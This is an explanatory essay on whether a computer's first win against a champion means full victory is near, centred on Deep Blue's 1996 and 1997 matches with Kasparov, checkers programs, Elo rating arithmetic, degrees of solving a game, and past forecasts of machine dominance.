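# Does a machine's first win against a champion mean full victory is near?

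## Human–machine matches and the meanings of full victory

On 10 February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. It was the first time a current champion had lost a game to a computer in a tournament setting, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. A reasonable observer that evening might have expected machines to win everything at chess within a few years, put the result down to one bad day, or asked how the machine had won before drawing a conclusion.

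The same question has come up in checkers, backgammon, Othello and Go, and later in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Artificial intelligence researchers took up board games early. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, described such a game as a "micro world" in which a small set of rules fixes everything that can happen, so a program can do without common sense and natural language. Researchers can also measure a program's skill against strong human players. Anybody can understand the result of a game against a champion, but its meaning depends on the terms of the contest and on what the observer counts as victory.

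### Kinds of contest

A program can win a game against a strong player and still lose the match, which is an agreed series of games against the same opponent. In May 1977 PAASLOW, a checkers program from Duke University, recovered from a lost position to beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in one game of a friendly match. It lost the match, with one win, two losses and two draws (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996, *Solving the Game of Checkers*). Players in a match usually take turns moving first, which evens out the advantage of the first move, and each has time between games to study how the other plays.

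The stakes of a match also matter. The backgammon program BKG beat the world champion Luigi Villa in a short exhibition match with no title on offer, and Allis suspected that Villa had not taken it seriously enough. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, was the first program to earn a place in a world championship, by finishing second to the champion, Marion Tinsley, at the 1990 U.S. Open. The governing bodies refused to sanction the title match, arguing that the championship was for humans. They created a separate man–machine title only after Tinsley had resigned the human one in protest. Tinsley won the match in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

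A long title match like that one is much better evidence than an exhibition, though the title can mislead. Chinook became world champion in 1994 because Tinsley withdrew for health reasons after six draws in their rematch. Schaeffer and Lake, who worked on the program, call this an unsatisfactory way to win a championship.

Chess players also classify games by thinking time. In standard or "classical" chess, the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) requires that each player have at least 120 minutes for a 60-move game if either is rated 2400 or higher. A rapid game allows each player more than 10 but less than 60 minutes, and a blitz game more than 3 and at most 10 (FIDE, 2023). FIDE occasionally changes the boundary for standard games, and for 2026 it has let approved major tournaments count games of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move as standard, which comes to 75 minutes over 60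 moves.

Short limits favour the machine, since a computer calculates a great deal in a few seconds and a hurried human overlooks things. As a result, the date of the first machine win against Kasparov depends on the format:

| Year | Program | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fritz | Informal blitz on a laptop | Fritz won 4 of about 35 games |
| May 1994 | Fritz | Five-minute games, tournament in Munich | Fritz won a game, then lost the play-off 4–1 |
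| 1994 | Pentium Genius | 25 minutes a side, Intel Grand Prix | One win and one draw for the program, which knocked Kasparov out |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue | Classical limits, six-game match | Deep Blue won the first game and lost the match 4–2 |

The source for the 1992 games is an account by ChessBase, which publishes Fritz. The sources for the two 1994 results are *Chess* and *Champion checked by silicon genius*, both from The Independent.

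In a handicap game, the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. In chess, that player may start without a piece or with less time on the clock; in Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. These games help measure the difference in strength between two players, but a machine that needs a handicap to win is still weaker than its opponent. FIDE does not rate rapid or blitz games in which the players have different amounts of time.

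### The Elo rating

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, who devised the system. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the same formula with the two ratings written out. Two equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. Take a player with a rating of 2500 against one with 2300. Here d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(-0.5), or about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over ten games the stronger player should collect about seven and a half points. At a difference of 400 the expected score rises to 0.91, ten times that of the opponent.

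An expected score combines wins and draws, so it is not the chance of winning. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg separated the two by fitting an equation for draws to about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. If the 2500 player has the white pieces against the 2300 player, the equation splits the expected score of 0.76 into roughly 61 wins, 30 draws and 9 losses in a hundred games. Berg puts the advantage of the white pieces at about 35 rating points.

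After each game, the system changes a player's rating by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for players who have reached 2400. Suppose two such players are 200 points apart and the weaker one, whose expected score is 0.24, wins. The winner gains 10 × (1 − 0.24), or 7.6 points, and the loser drops as many. The official formula therefore makes only a small correction after one surprising game, narrowing the gap to about 185 points.

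Results can also be used to estimate the difference in strength between players. Kasparov's 4–2 win over Deep Blue is a score of 0.67, which corresponds to a 125-point lead in FIDE's conversion table. A single won game is a score of 1.0, for which FIDE calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and lists 800 by convention. No one could therefore have calculated a rating gap from the 10 February game alone.

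A rating describes a player's standing within one pool of opponents, and FIDE does not rate a match in which one side is unrated, so a program cannot earn an official rating by beating a champion. Berg analysed human and computer games separately. The programs had ratings from 2,901 to 3,496 on their own list, while the best human, Magnus Carlsen, had 2,872 on FIDE's. Putting the difference between a program's rating and Carlsen's into the formula would give only a rough estimate, because the two lists are based on different sets of opponents.

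### From a first win to a solved game

"Victory" can mean at least four things, listed here roughly in ascending order. A first win is the first game or short contest that a machine wins against a champion or leading professional. A match win is victory over a champion in an agreed series of games. Dominance means that the best machine beats the best humans so regularly that nobody doubts the result beforehand. A game is solved when somebody has proved what happens if both sides play perfectly.

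Writers confuse even the two weakest meanings of victory, winning a game and winning a match. History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue* gives 11 May 1997, the day Deep Blue won its rematch with Kasparov, as the first time a human world champion lost to a computer "under tournament conditions". The Computer History Museum uses nearly the same words for the single game Deep Blue won in 1996. Both are defensible, since one is about a match and the other about a game, but a reader who sees only one could misdate the other event by fifteen months.

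In games where good players mostly draw, such as checkers, the sign of a machine's dominance is that it has almost stopped losing. By 1996 the checkers program Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world, more than 220 of them against grandmasters. Most of those games were probably draws, but the record still shows dominance by any sensible standard.

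Allis drew up a similar scale with colleagues in 1990 and used it to predict how strong programs would be in the year 2000. It runs from amateur through grandmaster and world champion to "over champion", meaning significantly stronger than the best human, and ends with solved. To count as world-champion level, a program needed a rating close to the champion's or a close match over many games. The forecast placed Go at amateur level, chess at world-champion level, and checkers, Othello and backgammon above the champion. The scale measures how strong a program is, so it has no level for a single win against a champion.

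### What it means to solve a game

The top rung causes the most confusion, because people use "solved" for quite different things. Schaeffer and Lake distinguish three senses in checkers:

- A game is publicly solved when the media have created the impression that it is, as happened after a program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel won one game in 1962.
- It is practically solved when a program plays better than every human without being perfect. Chinook in the mid-1990s is their example.
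- It is provably solved when somebody has determined the result of perfect play and a strategy that always achieves it. Checkers reached this stage in 2007, when a team under Schaeffer proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

Only the last of these is a solved game in the strict sense, for which Allis distinguishes three levels of proof. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the outcome of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The standard example is hex, where draws are impossible and an extra move never hurts. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but this argument doesn't identify the strategy. A game is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves the outcome from the starting position. Allis found one for go-moku, or five-in-a-row, that guarantees a win for the first player. A game is strongly solved if we have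 a strategy for every legal position, including those that arise only after a mistake. Tic-tac-toe and many chess endgames are strongly solved.

The two higher levels require a strategy that runs on reasonable resources, by which Allis meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes a move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, since a program could in principle search every line of play to the end.

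A proof can solve checkers without examining every position. Schaeffer and Lake counted about 5 × 10^20 positions and estimated that slightly under 10^18 of them could matter in reasonable play. The proof needs only one winning move where a side is winning, but it must check every move where a side is losing or drawing, to show that none is better. In the best case, this cuts the work to about the square root of 10^18, or 10^9 positions, although identifying those positions is the hard part.

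Solving a game means proving something about the game itself, whereas dominance describes how a player fares against others. For large games like checkers, the proof came after dominance, but a proof does not always produce a strong player. The proof for hex does not produce a program that can beat anyone. A program with a weak solution of tic-tac-toe may draw every game, even against a child, because the solution guarantees only a draw.

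Schaeffer and Lake therefore added a fourth level, "ultra-strongly solved", for a strategy that also improves the chances of doing better than the theoretical result against an opponent who makes mistakes. Chinook already did some of this by giving drawn positions slightly different values according to how promising they were. In tournaments, it won several drawn positions because the human failed to find the right line.

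### What a forecast has to name

Suppose someone had predicted on the evening of 10 February 1996 that machines would achieve full victory at chess within five years. If they meant a match win, the prediction came true in fifteen months. If they meant solving the game, it failed, and chess is still unsolved today, since complete tables of perfect play cover only positions with up to seven pieces. If they meant dominance, nobody could check the prediction without first agreeing on the opponents, the time limits and how many results would be enough.

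In 1965, the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. His forecast was wrong by more than three decades, but it could be checked because it named both an outcome and a date.

Most reactions to a first win are vaguer than that. When Pentium Genius knocked Kasparov out of the Intel Grand Prix in 1994, The Independent took it as a sign that human domination of chess would end. The Spectator thought that "no great conclusions" should be drawn about the instant demise of human domination, since the games were fast, Kasparov was nervous, and the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand later beat the program easily by exploiting flaws in it. Both could have been right, because neither said when human domination would end or what would count as its end.

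Such reactions reflect three views. Some people hold that a first win means full victory is near, because a machine that can beat a champion once will keep improving and the champion will not. Others answer that one win is weak evidence of what will follow, since chance, the format or an off day can produce it long before the machine is the stronger player. A third group sees the win as a warning only if it came from a method that can still be improved, rather than from a blunder or a favourable set of rules.

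## The view that a first win means the end is near

Charles Krauthammer, an American newspaper columnist, argued for this view in a 1996 essay for Time. Kasparov had lost the first game on 10 February but had since won the match. Krauthammer still told readers they need not wait for the rematch, because it was over. He relied mostly on the first game and the machine's speed.

### The 1996 match

Kasparov had been champion for eleven years and had long doubted computers' chess ability. In January 1988 he told a press conference in Paris that no computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, as its builders Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recount in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, translates a 1989 interview in which Kasparov said, "Never shall I be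 beaten by a machine!" He beat Deep Thought 2–0 that October.

By 1996 he had softened his view a little. Asked when a computer would beat the best human, he said 2010 or maybe never. He also wanted the whole $500,000 purse to go to the winner, but settled for $400,000 for the winner and $100,000 for the loser.

Most experts favoured him too, according to GPB's *Supercomputer beat human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026), but Chabris's *The Last Human Champion* recorded predictions ranging from 4–2 for the machine to 6–0 for Kasparov. Nobody had much evidence to base a prediction on, because the IBM team first ran the program on the full computer about two weeks before the match and turned down Kasparov's requests to see the training games.

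In game 1, Deep Blue, playing White, pushed a pawn on its 23rd move to a square where Kasparov could take it. Kasparov wrote in *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence* that he might have offered the same pawn himself, since it broke up Black's pawns and opened the board. He did not expect this from a computer, because programs judge a position mainly by counting material and he saw no forced way to win the pawn back. He learned afterwards that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves later.

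Kasparov then attacked the white king. Deep Blue kept taking pawns elsewhere because it had calculated that the attack would come one move too late. Kasparov resigned after 37 moves. He had used all but five minutes of his time, while the machine had used only 70 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Beats World Chess Champion*.

Kasparov had lost fast games to programs before, but this one gave each side two hours for 40 moves, and strong players associated the decisive move with human judgement. Opinions differed on how much credit the machine deserved. Kasparov called the game a masterpiece, while the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan asked how Kasparov could have played so horribly.

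The next day Kasparov won a six-hour game in which he gave up a pawn for an attack and kept control throughout. Games 3 and 4 were draws, though he needed a well-judged sacrifice to avoid losing the fourth. That left the match level at 2–2.

In game 5, Kasparov offered a draw on move 23 because he was low on time and thought it risky to play for a win. Deep Blue rated the position as slightly better for Kasparov, but its team declined because they wanted to learn more about the machine. Deep Blue soon played several weak moves and lost. In game 6 it finished a pawn ahead, but its pieces could barely move. Its record for the match was one win, two draws and three losses.

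### Krauthammer's argument

Krauthammer granted that Kasparov had won the match, as everyone expected. He thought the machine's win in game 1 mattered more because nobody had expected it. He denied that the win was a fluke, since the machine had held Kasparov level over four games. It did this by what he called brute force, meaning calculation at enormous speed.

In his account, Kasparov could still win because he could sense the shape of a game about 20 moves ahead, while Deep Blue could calculate only 10 or 15. With more computing power, the machine would eventually "see farther than Garry can feel", and Kasparov would lose 6–0. People would then stop playing against machines, just as they had stopped racing cars on foot, and the world championship would be played between machines.

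This is a forecast of dominance, which is much more than a match win. Krauthammer based it on the first win itself, the growth of computing power, and a comparison with Kasparov's last human challenger. Others who expected the machines to win soon could add that the best human players are close in strength.

### Proof that a machine can do it

A single win refutes anyone who said "never", as many people had. Winter quotes a 1963 book by the chess writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg, who thought humans would probably keep the championship for centuries unless somebody built a fantastically fast computer. At about the same time, the former world champion Vasily Smyslov said on Moscow television that a machine could not play better chess than a man.

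People who already expected machines to beat champions learned less from the win. Bobby Fischer, the future world champion, wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually take the title, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon. For someone like Fischer, the open question was when this would happen, and proof that it was possible didn't answer that.

A first win also proves only that a machine can win a game, and Kasparov learned from his loss. He wrote that in the last five games he tried to avoid giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate toward, because without one it played aimlessly. He also slightly changed the move order of a familiar opening so that Deep Blue could no longer properly use its stored games. These methods might not have worked for long. Murray Campbell, a member of the IBM team, said in Horgan's interview *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*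 that the rules allowed the team to change the program between games, although it had been cautious about doing so.

### Growing computing power

The argument from speed can be put into numbers. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and programmers call each half-move, by one side, a ply. Hsu and colleagues explain that every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program uses alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. If a machine becomes k times faster, its rating should therefore rise by

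gain = 200 × log(k) / log(6)

A doubling of speed is then worth about 77 points, and a thousandfold increase about 770.

Hsu and colleagues reasoned this way in 1990. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of roughly 2600. They planned a successor that would search a billion, more than a thousand times as many. If the relation between speed and rating held, they concluded, it would play at 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. They believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other improvements it might beat him as soon as 1992.

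By the same formula, Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996 implies that he was 125 rating points ahead of the machine. Joe Hoane, the team's programmer, told Horgan that computers double in speed every 18 months, which comes to about 50 rating points a year. If Kasparov's rating stayed the same, a machine improving at that rate would catch up in about two and a half years, by mid-1998. It would not lead him by 400 points, enough to expect a score of about five and a half out of six, until about 2006. So even if the argument from speed is right, it implies that a match win was near but that Krauthammer's 6–0 was about ten years away.

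However, the formula had been inaccurate near the top of the rating scale. Deep Blue in 1996 was about 130 times as fast as Deep Thought, so the formula put its rating at about 3150. Kasparov's record rating was 2900 on the scale that Hsu and colleagues used. Against a player with that rating, Deep Blue should have scored nearly five points out of six, but it scored two. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but the shortfall is consistent with the missed date of 1992.

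Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated an objection by the French commentator Pierre Nolot. Nolot noted that a machine rated 3400 would win almost every game of a long match against Kasparov, and asked why its builders promised only a serious challenge. Hsu replied in the same online discussion that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

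Krauthammer's figure for Deep Blue's speed, about 200 million positions a second at the height of game 1, was on the high side. The Computer History Museum gives 100 million for 1996, and Campbell used the same figure when he spoke to Horgan. IBM's *Deep Blue* does give 200 million, but for the machine that played in 1997. Chabris reports peaks of up to 400 million in special situations, so Krauthammer may have had a momentary reading. The discrepancy matters little, because doubling the speed adds only 77 rating points.

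His more important claim was that the machine saw everything within the next 10 or 15 moves. But C. J. Tan, who managed the IBM team, told Horgan that it examined all possible moves to a depth of 12 ply, or six moves by each side, and followed only some lines further.

Some chess problems lie beyond any such search depth. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, described one in a March 1993 online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X*. An isolated passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawns beside it. It wins some games, but in others its owner ties up every piece defending it and still loses it. A good human player can usually tell which will happen, but the deciding manoeuvres take too many moves for a program to search. Hyatt thought programs already searched well enough but lacked knowledge. He had once expected a machine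 to beat the champion in 2000, but now estimated 2010–2020.

Over a longer period, speed explains much of the improvement in computer chess. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted computer chess ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He attributed the rise to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. By the formula, at 200 points per ply, an increase of that size is worth about 1,800 of the 1,900 points gained. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 200-point figure came from machines in the middle of the same period. It still suggests that faster hardware would eventually get machines past the champion, though nobody could use it to predict the year.

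The next step, too, depended on more than speed. The Deep Blue that won the 1997 rematch searched about twice as many positions as the earlier version, but IBM had also given it a stronger evaluation function, better endgame databases and advice from more grandmasters.

The argument also assumes that human skill stands still, which is roughly true over a few years but was false during that week in Philadelphia. Grandmasters were learning how to play against computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep Blue's 'Thinking' Was Fast, but Not Deep* reports that they had recently increased their winning margin in the Harvard Cup, a contest against programs at 25 minutes a game.

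But IBM had more room to improve than Kasparov did. Deep Blue had run on 32 linked processors, and Tan said that a 128-processor computer stood in the same building. Hoane told Chabris that he and Hsu could make the machine up to five times faster for a rematch. By the formula, a fivefold speedup would add 180 points, more than Kasparov's lead.

### The narrow range at the top

Krauthammer's conclusion is more plausible if the best humans are close together in strength, though he did not argue this himself. A machine that improves steadily would then spend little time among them. It would lose easily for decades, compete with them for a few years, and then beat them all.

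The ratings broadly support this view. Hsu and colleagues put an average tournament player at about 1500, Deep Thought in 1990 at 2552, and Kasparov's record at about 2900. The machine had covered three-quarters of the distance from the average player to the champion. At 50 points a year, the remaining 350 points would take seven years, until 1997. Deep Blue did win a match that year, but the estimate was right partly by luck, because Deep Blue's speed grew much faster than the general trend and each doubling of speed seems to have added fewer points than the formula predicted.

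Kasparov disputed this argument as early as 1990. He conceded to Deep Thought's builders that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, then added, "But not Karpov and me!" He maintained that the very best players could prepare for the special weaknesses of machines. If so, the last few hundred rating points would be harder for a program to gain than earlier ones. The 1996 match partly supports his view, since he won three of the five games he played after seeing how Deep Blue worked.

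### One win in six and one win in eighteen

Krauthammer compared Deep Blue with Viswanathan Anand, whom he called the No. 2 human. Anand had won one of 18 games against Kasparov in their championship match five months earlier, while Deep Blue won its first game against him.

The comparison leaves out draws and losses. Anand drew 13 of his 18 games and lost four, so he scored 7½ points, or 42 per cent. Deep Blue scored two points out of six, or 33 per cent. Those scores correspond to a rating about 60 points below Kasparov's for Anand and about 125 below for Deep Blue. The machine won a larger share of its games, but it also lost half of them, while Anand lost fewer than a quarter of his.

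Stressing that Deep Blue was level after four games was also misleading. Anand led Kasparov 5–4 after nine games of their match, but Kasparov won four of the next five and kept his title comfortably. By Krauthammer's reasoning, an observer could have concluded after the ninth game that Kasparov's reign was over.

The two results show that Deep Blue was on a level with Kasparov's strongest challengers, which no machine had been before at classical time limits, but not that it was already a more dangerous opponent than Anand.

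### Who agreed, and by when

Many people close to the match shared Krauthammer's expectation, if not his urgency. Three weeks later, Horgan asked the Deep Blue team whether it was just a matter of time before the machine defeated Kasparov easily. Everyone nodded, though they had an obvious interest in the answer. But Chabris wrote that most computer experts and grandmasters also still believed a computer would comprehensively beat Kasparov or a successor.

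Even people who thought little of the machine's intelligence agreed. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said computers were "just overtaking humans" in certain intellectual activities. The philosopher John Searle took it for granted that people would build machines that played better chess than humans, and considered such machines no more important than pocket calculators. Kasparov himself thought he had "a few years left".

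Hardly any of them gave a date, but Tony Marsland, a computer chess pioneer at the University of Alberta, did. He said in *Chess Master Beats Computer* (Maclean's, 1996) that only the world's 20 or so most gifted players could still compete with computers, and that in "another five or 10 years" computers would be able to beat any human being.

Earlier forecasters had been more precise. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who also worked on artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. In 1986 the British chess master David Levy extended a graph of chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. COMPUTE! (1990), a computer magazine, reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer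 scientists and strong players estimated when a program would defeat the champion. The table compares these forecasts with the match win of May 1997.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy, from ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey of 43 experts, median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | By 1994 | 3 years early |
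| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| Kasparov | Before the 1996 match | 2010 or never | At least 13 years late |
| Marsland | February 1996 | 2001–2006 | 4 to 9 years late, if he meant a match win |

The forecasts based on rising ratings or faster hardware gave dates that were only a few years too early. Levy did worse when he used his own judgement. Three years after drawing his graph, he answered 2014 in the survey, which was 17 years too late.

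Some of the people who answered Phelps and Whitley's question in 1993 made separate predictions for a machine's first win in a game against the champion and its first win in a match, which Krauthammer treated as one event. Don Wedding expected the game win in 1996, which was right, and the match win in 2020. Roy Eassa guessed 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also named 1996 for the game but thought the match would never happen, because no champion would agree to play one after losing a game to a machine that kept getting stronger. Those who thought in 1996 that the end was near expected a much shorter delay between the two wins.

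Marsland's range is a fair way to score them. On that timetable, a machine should beat the champion in a match at classical time limits by February 2001 and reach dominance by February 2006. Deep Blue met the first deadline almost four years early. The second remained open, since even after the rematch Levy (1997) ranked the machine only among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Anand. Krauthammer gave no year, but he predicted results that anyone can check, namely 6–0 scores against the best humans and an end to matches between people and machines.

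## The view that a first win says little about what follows

Many chess experts gave less weight to Deep Blue's win in the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov than to the next five games, of which Kasparov won three and drew two. In their view, he had lost once to an unfamiliar opponent and had since become familiar with it. Krauthammer, in Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*, instead treated the first game as the one that mattered.

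### The case after the 1996 match

In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the Chinook team, and the computer scientist Aske Plaat write that Kasparov took the first game as a warning, studied how the program played and exploited its weaknesses. Most observers agreed that he had grown stronger as the match went on, and they expected his lead to grow had it continued.

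The last game made the strongest impression because by the end Deep Blue had hardly any useful moves left. Chabris reports that Anand said afterwards that he wondered what everybody had been worried about, and that he would happily keep his own "five positions per second".

Kasparov wrote in March 1996 that he expected to stay ahead because he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust his play, while the machine could not do the same to him. A champion who loses a game can play differently the next day, but a program keeps making the same kind of mistake until somebody rewrites it. If that is right, a machine's best chance comes in the first game, before the champion has seen how it plays, and a win there shows mainly that he was unprepared.

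Dennis DeCoste, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, doubted in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (1997) that brute force would be enough to beat Kasparov. Experiments had suggested that searching deeper improves a chess program less and less from about 10 ply onward, and Deep Blue was already past that depth. He also cited game 6 as evidence that machines were still no match for human flexibility.

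After the match, the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans, as he recalled in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

### Forecasts for the rematch

Kasparov and IBM agreed to play six more games at classical time limits in New York, from 3 to 11 May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat report that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 against the world's top players at Linares, and his rating had reached 2820, the highest of his career.

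The British grandmaster Raymond Keene correctly forecast that Kasparov would win the 1996 match 4–2. Two weeks before the rematch, Keene (1997) forecast the same score in *Mind-bending*. He knew that IBM had upgraded the machine, and believed it now searched a billion positions a second, five times the true figure. He still thought Kasparov's new insight into how computers "think" would make up for the upgrade.

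EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* describes the expert commentators as unanimous in predicting an easy win, and one of them as expecting Kasparov to win every game. Opinion outside that group was more divided. Chabris had warned in July 1996 that an improved machine might push Kasparov to the wall. In January 1997 the IBM team thought it had a better chance than before, according to Saunders (1997), in *Deeper Blue?*

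Ratings provide a check on the forecast of four points. In an interview with Comeau in *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University who officiated at the rematch, put the 1996 machine at 2700 and Kasparov at about 2800. He thought that doubling the machine's speed would add at least 60 rating points.

If Kasparov was rated 100 points above Deep Blue, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.64 per game, or 3.8 out of six. A 40-point lead gives 0.56 per game, or 3.3 out of six. An expected score of four points requires a lead of about 120, the lead implied by his 4–2 win in 1996. People who made the usual forecast therefore assumed that fifteen months of work by IBM would not narrow the gap, or that Kasparov would improve just as much. On Newborn's figures he was only a slight favourite. If half the games end in draws, a player rated 40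 points lower wins a six-game match about one time in four.

### What IBM changed

The new Deep Blue had 512 chess chips, up from about 200 in 1996, and searched about twice as fast. Hsu had also redesigned the chip. Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the team built much more knowledge of good and bad positions into the hardware.

Much of that knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who worked on the machine full time from August 1996. He played test games against it to find gaps in its knowledge, and the engineers filled them. Several other grandmasters tested it, including Miguel Illescas of Spain. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, helped tune the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores each position. His program TD-Gammon had taught itself to play backgammon about as well as the best humans.

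Half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) is by Herbert Simon, who had made the 1957 forecast, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. They tried to separate the effects of speed and knowledge. They estimated that each extra ply multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five. Doubling its speed therefore let it look only about half a ply further ahead, which was too little to explain how differently it played.

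Simon and Munakata credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge. They thought the machine had a large library of openings, scored positions better, and could now identify the type of position and adjust its priorities to suit. For example, it might value a bishop more highly with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They were judging from the outside, since IBM had published little about the program, but Campbell and Benjamin also said that its chess knowledge had advanced a great deal.

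The general direction of this work was public. A month before the match, Hsu said that the team had brought a lot of technology to Philadelphia and would now bring "a lot of human input", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep Blue Scientists Try Human Touch to Checkmate Kasparov*. But Kasparov could not see how the work had changed the machine's play, because IBM had published very few of its games. IBM could draw on a huge collection of his.

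Although DeCoste had doubts about brute force, he noticed a problem with Kasparov's argument about adjustment. Kasparov's play would presumably not change as fast as Deep Blue's might.

### The rematch

Kasparov prepared what chess players call anti-computer play, meaning moves that exploit programs' known weaknesses even if they would not be best against a human. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he described the method as avoiding early clashes, playing slowly, waiting for the machine to misjudge the position, and then making no tactical mistakes when the fighting started. He had said that he only needed to play a computer a few times to find its weaknesses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue*.

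The plan worked in game 1. Kasparov opened quietly with the white pieces and built a small advantage. When Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, the commentators began to worry about Kasparov, but he had foreseen the complications. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a kind of trade that programs tended to misjudge, and won the endgame by advancing his pawns. Afterwards nearly everyone seemed to predict a rout, although later analysis showed that Deep Blue had missed a draw.

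Its last move, which lost at once, came from a programming bug. Hoane fixed the bug that night, according to a passage from Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* that a forum user copied into *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

In game 2 Kasparov had Black and chose a passive opening that led to a closed position, where locked pawns leave few tactics to calculate. Programs had usually played such positions without a clear plan, but Deep Blue gradually restricted his pieces. At the critical point it could have won material with a queen move. It calculated for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, then made a bishop move that kept its advantage and gave Kasparov no counterplay.

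Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in this and could not believe that a computer had found the move. Schaeffer and Plaat explained more simply that the machine had searched far enough ahead to find what Kasparov would get in return for the lost material, and had evaluated the trade correctly.

Kasparov resigned soon afterwards. By the next day, chess players on the internet had found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other king can never escape. Deep Blue had missed it too, because the line was just too long for its search. Kasparov, who had underrated the machine before the game, admitted that he had trusted it not to allow a draw.

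Games 3, 4 and 5 were draws in which Kasparov did most of the pressing. In game 4 he reached an endgame that looked winning, and analysts later found at least one win he had missed. In game 5 he again had the better position, but Deep Blue let his pawn advance and drew by threatening perpetual check. The match was then tied at 2½–2½.

The last game took about an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played. On move 7 he pushed a pawn, which let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a winning attack. He resigned after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

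There are two explanations for the pawn move. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had accidentally played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed this, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. But Weber (1997) reports in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that, before the game was decided, Kasparov's adviser Michael Khodarkovsky called the opening a gamble on the computer's tendency to avoid giving up material.

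Kasparov later gave a similar account to Khodarkovsky's. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes him as saying that machines do not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain in sight, so he expected the knight to retreat. To his horror, Deep Blue took the pawn at once, and he concluded that its team had stored the move in advance. Onlookers took the horror on his face as proof of a slip, but it is also consistent with a failed gamble. If he did gamble, he lost the deciding game by relying on a weakness that IBM had already addressed.

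### Why the forecast failed

The experts had made their predictions as if Kasparov would face the 1996 machine again, and Kasparov made the same mistake. According to Weber, he told reporters that he had been sure the computer would make certain kinds of errors, and that it made them in game 1 and then stopped. Schaeffer and Plaat add that he refused to believe Deep Blue could play much better than commercial chess programs.

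Kasparov's preparation hurt his play, because he gave up the positions he played best to reach ones he thought computers played badly. Schaeffer and Plaat report a commentator's observation that with Black he kept choosing favourite openings of his great rival, Karpov. He lost games 2 and 6 in openings he knew mainly from playing White.

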